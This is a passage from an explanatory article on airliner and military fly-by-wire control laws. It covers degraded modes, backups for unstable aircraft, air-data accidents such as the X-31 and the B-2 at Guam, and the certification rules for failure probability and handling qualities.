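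If the crossover speed is 120 metres per second, a pull that raises C* by 1 at 70 metres per second (136 knots), roughly an approach speed, makes the nose rise at 3.0° per second and increases the load factor by 0.37 g. At 240 metres per second (467 knots), a cruise speed, the nose rises at 1.6° per second and the load factor increases by 0.67 g.

A law based on load factor alone would behave less evenly. To add 0.5 g, it would have to raise the nose at 4.0° per second on approach but only 1.2° per second in cruise. A law based on pitch rate alone, at 2.3° per second, would add 0.3 g on approach and 1 g in cruise, which is a violent pull for passengers. The blend keeps the aircraft responsive near the ground and comfortable at high speed.

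The Boeing 777 uses a related law, C*U, which adds the reference speed that the pilot sets with the trim switches.

### Why airspeed matters to the control law

In direct law there is no target to match. The elevator angle δ is the stick deflection s multiplied by a number K, the gain:

δ = K s

The effect of a given elevator angle depends on the dynamic pressure, ½ρV², the part of the lift formula containing air density and speed. BEA gives the true speed of an A330 at Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet as 461 knots, or 237 metres per second. The air density there is about 0.38 kilograms per cubic metre, so the dynamic pressure is about 10,700 pascals. At 140 knots near the ground, where the density is 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, the dynamic pressure is about 3,180 pascals, so the value at 35,000 feet is 3.4 times as high.

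The same elevator angle therefore produces about 3.4 times as much force in cruise as on approach. If 1° of elevator adds 0.1 g on approach, it would add about 0.34 g in cruise, ignoring the effects of flaps and Mach number. According to Rosay, certification rules require a margin of at least 0.3 g before the aircraft begins to buffet. In this example, less than 1° of elevator would use up that margin in cruise, while it would take 3° to add 0.3 g on approach.

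Engineers deal with this by gain scheduling, in which the computers change K with the flight condition. For the same stick movement to produce the same force, K would have to be inversely proportional to dynamic pressure, so the gain in cruise would be about 30% of the gain on approach.

Laws that use feedback, such as C*, need scheduling as well. The gain sets how much elevator the computers apply for a given difference between the target and the measured response. The aircraft responds sluggishly if the gain is too low and oscillates if it is too high, because the computers repeatedly overcorrect. Feedback can make up for a moderately wrong gain, and control engineers commonly require a system to stay stable if the gain doubles. But a gain set for approach would be 3.4 times too high in cruise.

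Without a reliable airspeed, the computers cannot calculate the dynamic pressure or set the right gain for it. The last good value would work for a while but would become wrong as the aircraft slowed or descended. Designers therefore use fixed gains, which have to be low enough for high speed and high enough for landing.

Designers can narrow the compromise with measurements that do not depend on air data. Traverse and colleagues describe how the gains in Airbus's direct law change with the positions of the slats and flaps. Crews extend these only at low speed, so their position is a rough substitute for an airspeed reading. An aircraft with its flaps retracted can still vary its speed by a factor of 1.5, which changes the dynamic pressure by a factor of 2.25. On the A320, the maximum elevator angle in direct law also depends on the centre of gravity, because an aircraft needs more elevator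 when its weight is far forward and is more sensitive when its weight is far back.

Within these limits, designers have to decide which flight condition to favour. Rosay reports that Airbus test pilots try to make direct law as placid as possible at high altitude, with enough control for basic manoeuvres but not for sharp ones. This is sensible because a pilot can pull further if the response is too weak, but may already have overshot if it is too strong.

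A reliable substitute for the lost airspeed data would remove much of the need for fixed gains. Airbus' *A330 A340 Digest of available enhancements* (2026) includes a digital backup speed, but lists it among improvements to what the crew can see. The digest also lists an autopilot that is more robust to air data failures.

### Boeing's three modes and Embraer's two

In secondary mode, the Boeing 777's primary flight computers still calculate the surface movements, but in a simpler way. Bartley gives total loss of air data as one possible trigger. The aircraft loses the autopilot and envelope protection. SKYbrary also lists yaw damping, gust suppression, tail strike protection and compensation for uneven thrust among the functions that stop working or work less well. The elevator and rudder become more sensitive at some speeds, as one would expect if the gains no longer follow the airspeed.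 Bartley states that the aircraft can fly for a long time in this mode but is not allowed to depart in it.

In direct mode, the electronic units that drive the actuators ignore the primary computers and follow the pilot's commands. The system enters this mode automatically if all three primary computers fail or the electronic units lose contact with them. The pilots can also select it with a switch, which is useful when a computer acts on false data. On the A321 with the frozen vanes, the crew had to force the change of law by switching off air data units.

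Losing protection also changes less on a Boeing than on an Airbus. Protection on a 777 only adds resistance to the controls at the limits, while on an Airbus it stops the pilot from exceeding them.

Embraer's first-generation E-Jets have only two levels, normal and direct. ANAC, the Brazilian aviation regulator, describes the jets' fly-by-wire system as analogue and open-loop, meaning that, unlike a C* law, it does not measure and correct the aircraft's response. In normal mode, flight control modules adjust the elevator and rudder commands according to airspeed. imibo's *Flight Control Module (FCM)* also lists angle-of-attack limiting, yaw damping and automatic corrections for thrust and flap changes. When the modules stop working, the aircraft is in direct mode, and the pilot loses these functions and the autopilot. For the elevator, the pilot mostly loses gain scheduling, the adjustment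 of commands for airspeed. In the newer E2 generation, Embraer replaced this system with one that has several modes.

### When all the computers fail

If an A320 or an older A330 loses all its flight control computers, the sidestick stops working. The pilot controls pitch with the trim wheel, which moves the stabiliser, and turns the aircraft with the rudder pedals. The rudder swings the nose, and the aircraft rolls after a short delay. Airbus tells pilots to make a small input and wait for the response before making another.

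This mechanical backup still needs hydraulic pressure to move the surfaces. Airbus intends it for keeping the aircraft steady while the crew restores electrical power or resets the computers, not for landing.

*A380 Flight Controls overview* (Le Tron, 2007) describes how Airbus gradually replaced the mechanical links. The A330 and A340 added a damper with its own small hydraulically driven generator to reduce Dutch roll, an oscillation in which the aircraft yaws and rolls from side to side. The A340-600 then introduced an electrically controlled rudder with a separate backup supply. Traverse and colleagues report that Airbus later adopted the electrical rudder for all new A330s and A340s.

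The A380 has an electrical backup instead of a mechanical one. A hydraulic motor drives a small generator, which powers a separate control module with two gyros and analogue electronics. The module moves the elevators, ailerons and rudders in response to the sidestick and pedals, and damps pitch and yaw. Pilots trim with switches instead of a wheel. The A350 has a similar backup, but its module is digital.

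The electrical backup is clearly better for the pilot, because the sidestick still works in both pitch and roll. Flying with a trim wheel and pedals is an unusual skill that a crew would need in an emergency. But cables have little in common with the system they replace, so a software error or an electrical fault is unlikely to disable both. An electrical backup must get this independence from its own power supply, separate wiring and different electronics. The A380's analogue module has the added advantage that it cannot share a programming error with digital computers.

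Airbus also changed what powers the A380's control surfaces, replacing one of the three hydraulic systems on earlier aircraft with two electrical systems, according to its *Flight control system more redundancy to enhance resilience* (2025). Some actuators contain their own electric motor and pump, so they can work without a central hydraulic supply. According to Le Tron, any one of the four power systems is enough to control the aircraft. This protects against the loss of hydraulic systems, whereas the backup module replaces lost computers or electrical power and needs hydraulic pressure to run its generator.

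On the 777, cables connect the pilot's wheel to one pair of spoilers, and levers in the cockpit can move the stabiliser mechanically. SKYbrary describes these mechanical links as enough for straight and level flight until the electrical system recovers. Air Facts Journal notes that the 787 has no such mechanical backup.

### Many steps or few

The argument for having many steps is that they let the pilot keep functions that still work after a partial failure. If an aircraft in cruise lost its airspeed data and had only normal and direct law, the pilot would have to trim by hand and control an elevator 3.4 times as powerful as on approach, while also working out how fast the aircraft was flying. In alternate 2, the computers still handle load factor and trim.

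But each extra level means more for engineers to test and more for pilots to learn. Two levels allow one possible downward change, three allow three, and the A330's five allow ten. Pilots also can't know everything they have lost from the level's name alone, because one failure that leads to alternate 2 may leave the gentle corrections near the limits while another removes them.

The number of levels matters less to a pilot than how many of them handle differently. The 777 has three modes, but SKYbrary describes its handling in secondary and direct mode as very similar, so a pilot who has practised one can largely manage the other. Above its mechanical backup, the A330 handles in three ways. Normal and alternate 1 laws feel alike, alternate 2 combines direct roll control with automatic pitch control, and direct law gives direct control of both roll and pitch. Airline pilots can practise degraded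 handling only in a simulator.

Alternate 1 seems the easiest to learn because the pilot flies it like normal law. The similarity also makes it risky, since a pilot who has missed the cockpit messages may not discover that the stall limit is gone until the stall warning sounds. Direct law is harder to fly, but a pilot who takes the controls will notice the difference almost at once. An intermediate law is therefore worth having when it spares the crew a difficult task, as alternate 2 does in cruise, but only if the crew can tell which protections are missing without testing them.

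## What if the aircraft cannot be flown without its computers?

A pilot can still fly an airliner by hand after each step down in control law. Some military aircraft have no reversion mode that allows this. Their designers chose relaxed static stability, which leaves the aircraft with little or no natural tendency to return to its trimmed angle of attack, so computers must supply the missing stability. If the stick moved the surfaces directly, as in direct law, the pilot would have to balance the aircraft continuously. In the most unstable designs, a disturbance grows faster than a pilot can realistically correct it.

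### What designers gain

One reason is lower drag. Flight Journal notes that the downward push of a conventional tail adds drag. The wing has to carry this push as well as the aircraft's weight, so if the tail pushes down with 5% of the weight, the wing must produce lift equal to 105% of it. The drag from producing lift grows with the square of the lift, so it rises by about 10%. Moving the centre of gravity back reduces the tail's downward push, but also reduces stability.

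The other reason is agility. A stable aircraft resists the change in angle of attack that the pilot wants, while an unstable one needs only a small movement of a control surface to start turning its nose. Stopping that motion is harder, and *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft* (Bosworth and Cox, 1989) explains that it takes most of the control power. The X-29 was a research jet with forward-swept wings and canards, which are small control surfaces ahead of the wing. Its designers were unsure of their mathematical models, so they used the control law to limit how quickly the nose could start to move, and pilots found the aircraft sluggish in pitch. Engineers could make it more responsive only after they had used flight tests to correct the models.

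Engineers express static stability as a static margin, which is how far the centre of gravity lies ahead of the position that would make the aircraft neutrally stable, as a percentage of the wing's average front-to-back width. A negative margin means the aircraft is unstable. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) gives a margin of -8% for the AFTI/F-16, a research version of the F-16 fighter, and nearly -40% for the X-29, which it compares to a weather vane mounted backwards.

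### How fast a disturbance grows

In an unstable aircraft, a small disturbance x₀ grows exponentially if nothing corrects it:

x(t) = x₀ e^(λt)

Here λ is the growth rate per second. The time in which the disturbance doubles is

T = ln 2 / λ

Gera puts the X-29's doubling time at 0.14 seconds at its maximum dynamic pressure, and Bosworth and Cox give about 0.15 seconds for the worst flight condition. A doubling time of 0.15 seconds means a growth rate of 4.6 per second.

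Suppose a pilot needs 0.3 seconds to notice a disturbance and move the stick. The error doubles twice in that time, so if a gust raised the nose by 0.5°, the error would reach 2° before the first correction acted. A correction sized for 0.5° would be far too small.

| Doubling time | Growth in 0.3 seconds | Growth in 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s (X-29 at its worst) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 s | 2 times | 10 times |
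| 6 s (a very mild instability) | 1.04 times | 1.12 times |

The doubling time changes with the flight condition. If the aircraft's natural damping is small, the growth rate rises with the square root of both the dynamic pressure and the negative static margin. At a quarter of the dynamic pressure, the X-29's doubling time would therefore be about 0.3 seconds. An X-29 with the AFTI/F-16's margin would also have a doubling time of about 0.3 seconds at full dynamic pressure. The comparison is rough because the two aircraft differ in size and weight, but it shows how much more demanding the X-29 was than earlier unstable aircraft.

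### The fastest instability a person can control

Jex, McDonnell and Phatak devised a laboratory test of this limit in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research* (1966). A person tries to keep an unstable error under control while the apparatus gradually increases the rate at which the error grows. The score is the growth rate at which the person loses control. Jex and colleagues found that the score depends mainly on the person's effective time delay, the lag between seeing an error and acting on it.

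A simple model shows why. Suppose the person corrects in proportion to the error, but acts on what it was τ seconds earlier:

dx/dt = λ x(t) − k x(t − τ)

The number k is the strength of the correction. If k is smaller than λ, the error grows faster than the person removes it. If k is too large, the person overshoots, because the correction answers an error that has since changed. The range of workable values for k narrows as the growth rate or the delay increases, and disappears when λτ reaches 1. Control is therefore possible only if

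λ < 1/τ, or T > 0.69 τ

The error must grow by less than a factor of 2.7 during one delay, so the fourfold growth in the example is too much.

In this model, the shortest doubling time that a person with a delay of 0.3 seconds can control is 0.21 seconds. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit is 0.14 seconds, about the same as the X-29's doubling time at its worst. A practised person who watches a single display and expects the disturbance might therefore just control such an instability in a laboratory, especially by learning to anticipate the motion. A pilot in flight would find it much harder, because the aircraft's inertia and actuators add their own delays and the failure comes as a surprise. Even a pilot who could hold the aircraft for a few seconds would have no attention left to navigate or land.

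### What replaces the manual fallback

Computers can stabilise the X-29 because they react much faster than a pilot. They calculate new commands 40 times a second, or six times in the 0.15 seconds it takes a disturbance to double. If one computer fails, another takes over.

*Operational Viewpoint of the X-29A Digital Flight Control System* (Chacon and McBride, 1988) describes three digital computers that exchange data every cycle and check that their outputs match. A separate circuit then sends the middle of the three commands to the actuators. Bosworth and Cox state that the system should remain operational after one sensor failure and safe after a second.

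With four channels, three remain after the first failure, enough to outvote a second bad one. The B-2 bomber, a tailless flying wing, has four flight control computers. But extra channels of the same kind don't help against common-mode failures.

The X-29 therefore also has an analogue backup in each channel, with its own gyros and pressure sensors. According to Chacon and McBride, this backup, which they call analog reversion, can recover the aircraft from anywhere in its flight envelope. NASA had earlier tested an analogue backup on an F-8 fighter with digital flight controls. *Mechanization of and experience with a triplex fly-by-wire backup control system* covers 42 flights by six pilots, who found the handling satisfactory throughout the range they tested. The F-8 was naturally stable, though, so this test was less demanding than one on the X-29 would have been. The Space Shuttle had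 a digital backup, a fifth computer that ran separately written software in case one fault disabled the other four.

The paper on the F-8 also discusses the difficulty of synchronising the backup with the primary system. If the backup commands different control surface positions from the primary when it takes over, the surfaces jump. In a stable aircraft the resulting motion tends to die away, but in an unstable one the backup must correct it at once.

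The X-29 also has a mode called "direct electrical link", which sounds like an airliner's direct law. The computers select it when there is weight on any wheel. Chacon and McBride call the name misleading because the mode can still stabilise the aircraft if something fails around take-off or landing.

Designers can also make a backup less dependent on air data by fixing its gains. But on an unstable aircraft, too low a gain can be fatal, because the corrections no longer keep up with the growing error. The gain must stay between lower and upper limits that both change with the flight condition. When Bosworth and Cox later retuned the X-29's main control law, they set a minimum gain margin of 6 decibels, or a factor of two. Dynamic pressure usually changes by more than that between cruise and landing.

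The X-29's designers originally wanted fixed gains for the analogue backup, but simulations showed that these could not cover the whole flight envelope. The aircraft therefore first flew with fixed gains in a restricted envelope, and engineers installed the full system in autumn 1985. The later version uses fixed gains only for take-off and landing. At other times it adjusts the gains according to impact pressure, the extra pressure that speed produces in a Pitot probe. The backup has separate sensors, but it still needs a speed measurement for most of the flight. Fixed gains protect well against false airspeed near landing speed, where the range is narrow, but poorly across the whole envelope of a very unstable aircraft.

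### The X-31, January 1995

The X-31 was an unstable US-German research jet that could steer with its engine exhaust at very high angles of attack. On 19 January 1995, the German test pilot Karl-Heinz Lang was returning to Edwards Air Force Base in California near the end of a 43-minute flight when ice formed in the probe that measured airspeed. The computers used the false airspeed reading to adjust the controls for slower flight. According to Levine's article *X-31's loss*, in the newspaper of NASA's Dryden research centre, the aircraft began to oscillate in all axes and then pitched up to an angle of attack of 90°. Lang ejected and survived with serious injuries.

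Engineers had replaced the aircraft's original heated Pitot tube with a Kiel probe, which measures airspeed better at high angles of attack but had no working heater in this installation. A NASA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that researchers had thought heating unnecessary in the desert. According to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 24-07* (2024), the unheated probe had been on the aircraft for 20 months and more than 300 flights. Wind tunnel tests after the accident showed that the Kiel probe was more prone to icing than the original tube.

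Simulations had already shown that ice in the system could cause a loss of control in some circumstances. The mission rules prohibited flight in cloud or precipitation but did not separately prohibit flight in icing conditions. Engineers had circulated a notice about the new probe without checking that everyone had read and understood it.

There were also warnings during the flight:

1. Lang noticed that his instruments looked wrong and told the control room that he was switching on the Pitot heat. The chief engineer could not hear him clearly through static.
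2. Engineers in the control room saw that the airspeed did not fit the altitude, but they did not tell the whole team or grasp what it meant.
3. As Lang prepared the aircraft for landing, he said that he was leaving the heat on. Only then did a controller tell him that the switch did nothing.
4. The pilot of the aircraft flying alongside could hear the control room but not Lang, so he missed half of the conversation.

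The X-31 had another control mode that the pilot could select manually. The chief engineer later said that this mode could have saved the aircraft, and that better communication might have led the team to consider it. That judgement was made in hindsight, but it is reasonable because both Lang and the control room had seen signs that the airspeed reading was wrong before the aircraft went out of control.

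The computers had no comparable way to detect the error. Flight International reported that the blocked tube supplied the cockpit instruments, the flight control computers and the control room. The chief engineer described the air data as redundant electronically but not mechanically. Each computer could work correctly and give the same results as the others because they all used the same false pressure reading. The backup mode therefore depended on a person recognising the problem, and the people who had parts of the evidence did not put them together in time.

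The investigators recommended training in safety analysis, a procedure for notifying every team member of design changes, and modifications to the second X-31 to prevent similar single-point failures. That aircraft flew at the Paris Air Show in June 1995.

### The B-2 at Guam, February 2008

On 23 February 2008, a B-2 crashed at Andersen Air Force Base on Guam 17 seconds after lift-off. Both pilots ejected, and the loss cost $1.4 billion. *The Unknown Known* (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), a NASA safety presentation drawing on the US Air Force's accident investigation, traces the cause to a calibration about an hour earlier.

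The B-2 has 24 air data sensors. Moisture had got into three of them, and the crew saw a message that the air data system needed calibration. The technicians followed the published procedure, which adjusted the three wet sensors, and the message disappeared. When the pilots later switched on the sensor heaters, as their checklist required, the three sensors dried out. The corrections for moisture remained, so these sensors gave false readings.

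Two indications of the error were visible in the cockpit. The altimeter was wrong by 136 feet, but the runway had no sign showing the airfield's elevation for the pilots to check it against. During the take-off roll, an air data caution light came on for several seconds and then went out. The indicated speed was already above 100 knots, the speed beyond which the crew commits to taking off, so the pilots continued. Their actual speed was 12 knots lower than indicated.

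The aircraft took off at too low a speed. The computers then calculated a negative angle of attack, although the real angle was positive, and raised the nose to 30°. The heavy aircraft, low and slow, stalled. The pilots ejected when the left wingtip touched the ground.

The computers on Qantas Flight 72 also responded correctly to a false angle of attack, but they lowered the nose. That crew had 37,000 feet in which to recover, while the B-2's crew had almost no height. Even if the B-2 had had a mode that ignored air data, the pilots would have had to diagnose the error and select that mode within seconds. They could have stopped before take-off if they had known what the altimeter error or an earlier warning meant.

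Some technicians knew how to avoid the problem. During a deployment to Guam in 2006, crews had found moisture in the sensors, and the contractor's engineers had suggested drying them with the heaters before calibration. Nobody added this step to the written procedure. Many people thought the calibration was a harmless adjustment of the altimeter and did not realise that it changed the data used to control the aircraft. Even the investigators had to consult design engineers who had left the programme more than ten years earlier. According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults computer in Guam B-2 crash*, the Air Force now requires crews to turn the heaters on before every calibration.

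The calibration was particularly harmful because it removed the only evidence that something was wrong with the three wet sensors, which was that their readings differed from those of the other 21. The technicians made the readings agree without finding out why they had differed.

### A false signal can select the wrong law

The computers also use sensor data to select the control law. Gera was concerned about this before the X-29's first flight. The aircraft's control laws changed significantly at liftoff and landing, and engineers doubted that their simulator could reproduce the exact sequence of events.

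An F-35 crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska after a failure of this kind. Its nose wheel had jammed at an angle, and the pilot spent 50 minutes consulting engineers from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, according to Alaska Public Media's *Frozen landing gear led to F-35 crash at Eielson, Air Force says* (2025). The engineers recommended two touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway and immediately takes off again. Alert 5's *Ice formation from contaminated hydraulic fluid led to F-35A flight control failure* reports that ice then stopped the main landing gear legs from extending fully, and several sensors signalled that the aircraft was on the ground. The computers switched to the control law for ground handling while the aircraft was flying. It became uncontrollable, and the pilot ejected.

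Neither the F-35's computers nor its law for normal flight had failed. A designer could reduce the risk by requiring other evidence, such as airspeed or height above the ground, before the computers select a ground law. But an extra condition can delay the change after a real landing, when the pilot needs the ground law to keep the aircraft on the runway.

### Why airliners keep some stability

Airliner designers take only a small part of the benefit of relaxed stability. The newer fly-by-wire system on Embraer's second-generation E-Jets, for example, allows a horizontal tail of 250 square feet instead of 280, which saves about 1.5% in fuel. The Boeing 777 also has slightly relaxed stability in pitch.

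These aircraft remain flyable in direct law because they are naturally stable enough for a pilot to control. A pilot could also manage a very mild instability. A disturbance that doubled in six seconds would grow by less than 4% during the pilot's 0.3-second delay, compared with 300% on the X-29 at its worst. The pilot would have to keep correcting, which is tiring, but each correction would arrive before the error had grown much.

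More relaxed stability would save more fuel, but the airliner would then depend on at least one stabilising computer and its sensors. Designers of military aircraft can accept this partly because the crew have ejection seats. All four people aboard the X-31, the B-2 and the F-35 survived by ejecting. Airline passengers cannot eject, so an airliner that no pilot could fly by hand would need a stabilising system that practically never fails. Working computers alone would not be enough, since the X-31 and B-2 were both lost while their computers were still running.

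## What must a degraded aircraft still be able to do?

A pilot must still be able to fly and land the aircraft after any failure that regulators consider realistically possible. How well it must fly depends on how likely the failure is. A fault that every aircraft will probably have at some time must cause no more than slight trouble, while one that could kill everyone on board must be so rare that nobody expects it to happen to any aircraft of that type. The manufacturer therefore has to estimate how often each failure will occur and how bad the result will be, which usually includes predicting what the pilots will do.

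### How often each kind of failure may happen

The general US rule for aircraft systems is 14 CFR 25.1309, and EASA's equivalent is CS 25.1309. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September, revised the US rule and brought it closer to the European one. The US rule defines the classes of failure and their permitted frequencies in words, and the regulators' guidance adds the numbers.

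| Failure condition | Effect | How often it may occur | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | It may be probable | None |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Several times in the life of a number of aircraft | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, or a few serious or fatal injuries | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
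| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

If 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 100,000 hours in their lives, these limits would allow the fleet 1,000 occurrences of a given major failure, ten of a hazardous one and 0.1 of a catastrophic one.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last limit comes from a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. Dividing that target equally among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident gives each condition a limit of one occurrence in a billion hours. An aircraft with more than 100 such conditions could therefore meet every individual limit and still miss the overall target.

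A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely the failure is. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on section 25.1309, treats failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If two angle-of-attack vanes freeze after the same wash, that counts as a single failure.

One event like the Qantas pitch-down in 28 million flight hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is within the limit for a hazardous condition but 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one, although a single event gives only a rough estimate.

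Hidden failures complicate the calculation because a backup can break without anyone noticing until the crew needs it. For a catastrophic condition that takes two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight, the 2024 rule sets two limits. The probability that the hidden failure is already present must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the remaining failure must be remote, meaning no more than 1 in 100,000 per hour. A design at both limits would have a combined rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ten times too high, so at least one of the two probabilities must be below its limit.

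Regular checks keep the first probability low. If a part fails unnoticed once in a million hours and mechanics test it every 2,000 hours, an average of 1,000 hours have passed since the last test, so the chance that it has already failed is about 1 in 1,000. The rule requires such checks where the safety assessment depends on them.

### What the flight controls must still do

Section 25.671, which covers flight controls, requires "continued safe flight and landing" even if any one part of the system fails. The same applies when several parts fail together, unless the manufacturer shows that the combination is extremely improbable. The FAA's *Control Systems* (2024) defines "continued safe flight and landing" as controlled flight and a landing at an airport without needing more skill or strength than the average pilot has.

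Direct law has to meet this standard, because an aircraft may have to land in it. The A330's mechanical backup would have difficulty meeting it, since Airbus does not intend the backup for landing. A manufacturer can rely on such a backup only if a lasting loss of all the computers is extremely improbable.

Section 25.671 also contains these requirements:

- If all engines fail, the pilot must be able to control the aircraft, approach and flare for a landing, and stop on the runway. A flare for ditching in water must also be possible.
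- The controls must respond properly in any attitude and must not hinder recovery. For aircraft with envelope protection, the FAA's guidance extends this check to attitudes outside the protected range, where the A330 uses its abnormal attitudes law.
- If a control surface jams, any further failures that would prevent a safe landing must have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.
- The crew must receive an indication when the controls are near the limit of their authority, and an alert when a change of mode significantly affects handling.

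Section 25.672, which the 2024 rule did not amend, applies when an aircraft needs stability augmentation or another automatic system to meet the handling requirements. If that system fails, the pilot must be able to counter the initial effect without exceptional skill, either by switching off the faulty part or by moving the controls in the normal direction. After a single failure, the aircraft must be safely controllable at any speed and altitude within its approved limits, but it has to meet the full manoeuvring requirements only within a smaller range described in the flight manual.

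When the A321's vanes froze, the captain could counter the false command with the stick, but the crew took almost an hour to find out what to switch off.

A failed control system can also expose the structure to higher loads. In direct law, for example, the computers no longer hold the pilot within 2.5 g. A new section, 25.302, therefore requires manufacturers to calculate structural strength with the system working and with it failed. After a failure, the required margin depends on how much time aircraft spend in that condition:

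Q = T × P

Q is the probability of the failure per hour (P) multiplied by the average number of hours the aircraft then flies with it (T). A failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours and lasts five hours gives a Q of 5 × 10⁻⁵. A lower Q permits a smaller structural safety factor. If the factor drops below 1.25, the crew must receive an indication.

The FAA first proposed to delete the general failure requirements from section 25.671 because section 25.1309 already covers them. Airbus, Boeing and several regulators asked it to keep them, partly so that manufacturers would not have to meet different US and European rules. The FAA agreed, although it regards the two sets of requirements as functionally equivalent. Some differences from EASA's rules remain. For example, the US text makes an exception for jams just before touchdown if the manufacturer has minimised the risk, while EASA allows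 this only in its guidance. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations, still showed the 2024 wording of section 25.671 in February 2026.

### Rating how hard an aircraft is to fly

"Safe" and "controllable" leave room for argument, so test pilots use a common scale. George Cooper of NASA and Robert Harper of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory published it in 1969. The pilot flies a defined task with two standards of performance, desired and adequate. In a cruise test, for instance, the desired standard might be to stay within 100 feet of an altitude and the adequate one within 200 feet. The pilot then answers up to three questions:

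1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, the rating is 10.
2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7 to 9.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4 to 6, and if so, it is 1 to 3.

The scale rates the aircraft and the task together, so the same aircraft could receive a 3 for holding altitude in calm air and a 7 for landing in a crosswind.

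The US military specification MIL-F-8785C grouped handling qualities into three levels and tied them to the probability of failure. Its successor, MIL-STD-1797, kept the levels. The military probabilities apply within the range of flight conditions the aircraft needs for its missions. For civil aircraft, the FAA describes a Handling Qualities Rating Method in Advisory Circular 25-7D, its guide to flight testing. The three systems correspond roughly as follows.

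| Cooper-Harper rating | Pilot's experience | Military level | How often failures may cause it | FAA term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Desired performance with little or no extra effort | 1 | No limit | Satisfactory |
| 4 to 6 | Desired performance with moderate extra effort, or only adequate performance with more | 2 | Less than once in 100 flights | Adequate |
| 7 to 9 | Control, but not adequate performance at a tolerable workload | 3 | Less than once in 10,000 flights | Controllable |
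| 10 | Loss of control | None | Not acceptable | None |

In the FAA's method, "adequate" means good enough to continue the flight and land. "Controllable" is acceptable only temporarily, and only if the pilot can return to a safer condition where handling is at least adequate.

The method multiplies the probabilities of the failure, the part of the flight envelope and the level of turbulence. Normal flight and light turbulence each count as 1. Flight in the wider operational envelope and moderate turbulence each count as 1 in 1,000, and flight at the envelope's outer limits and severe turbulence each count as 1 in 100,000. The rarer the combination, the poorer the handling is allowed to be. Evaluators can ignore combinations with a probability below one in a billion.

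The FAA has also considered such ratings for mechanical failures. In a task for its rulemaking advisory committee, it gave a handling qualities rating system as an example of how to judge an aircraft with a jammed control (FAA, 1998).

### Losing airspeed in cruise

An A330 can change to alternate 2 if ice blocks two of its three Pitot probes in cruise. A reasonable round estimate is that this happens once in a million flight hours. BEA counted 16 incidents between February 2005 and March 2009 in which ice or water had possibly blocked at least two probes on an A330 or A340 in cruise. The two types had flown about 28 million hours in their whole service history, which would average one incident per 1.75 million hours. Because the incidents all fell within about four years, the rate in that period must have been higher.

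| Turbulence | Calculation | Combined probability | Handling required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10⁻⁶ × 1 × 1 | 10⁻⁶ | Adequate |
| Moderate | 10⁻⁶ × 1 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | Controllable |
| Severe | 10⁻⁶ × 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ | None, because the combination is too rare |

Alternate 2 would probably pass in light turbulence, because pitch handling hardly changes and Rosay found the direct roll control easy.

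Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if failure and turbulence are independent, and here they are not. The ice crystals that block probes occur in and around storm clouds, where turbulence is common. If half of all blockages happened in moderate turbulence, the combined probability would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times the figure in the table. "Controllable" would then be too low a standard, and evaluators should require adequate handling in moderate turbulence too.

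The same problem affects the flight envelope. A pilot without a reliable airspeed reading is more likely to fly too fast or too slowly, but the method treats an excursion beyond normal speeds as a rare event that coincides with the failure by chance. A careful evaluator would use the probability of turbulence or an excursion given that the probes have just iced up.

### The Pitot probes and the assumed crew

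Airbus classified a sudden drop in several indicated airspeeds as a major condition. According to BEA, this classification assumed that crews were trained in the unreliable airspeed procedure. The failure rate was one per million hours, which is a tenth of the maximum allowed for a major condition but ten times the maximum for a hazardous one.

Whether the rate was acceptable therefore depended on how the failure was classified, which depended largely on how well the pilots could cope. Under the current definition, a failure is hazardous if the workload is so high that the crew "cannot be relied upon to perform their tasks accurately or completely". The categories in force when the A330 was certified had slightly different names, but the judgement was much the same.

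The probes had passed tests stricter than the regulations required. The regulations covered supercooled water, which stays liquid below freezing. Airbus specified ten tests for these conditions, with reduced heating power. It multiplied the amount of water by 1.5 to 2 to allow for the probe's position on the aircraft, then doubled it as a safety margin. It also added 16 tests, some with ice crystals assumed to be 1 millimetre across.

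No wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions a crew might meet, and scientists did not know exactly what clouds above 30,000 feet contained, so passing the tests was weak evidence of how often probes would ice up in service. The incidents were better evidence, but the classification also affected who learned of them. Airbus had to report to EASA any failure that could create an unsafe condition, but it could close less serious cases itself. For each of the 16 incidents, it concluded that the systems had worked as designed and that the failure was still classified as major, so it did not have to notify EASA.

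Between November 2005 and September 2008, EASA learned of no further cases on these aircraft. The French civil aviation authority then forwarded EASA a letter from Air Caraïbes, which had lost airspeed indications on two A330s and decided to replace the probes on its whole A330 fleet. At a meeting that December, Airbus presented 17 cases since 2003, nine of them from 2008, and could not explain the increase. In February 2009, the manufacturer Thales found that its newer probe performed better in severe icing than the model Air Caraïbes was replacing. On 30 March, EASA confirmed the "major" classification, decided not to make the newer probes mandatory and noted that it had asked Airbus for an annual report.

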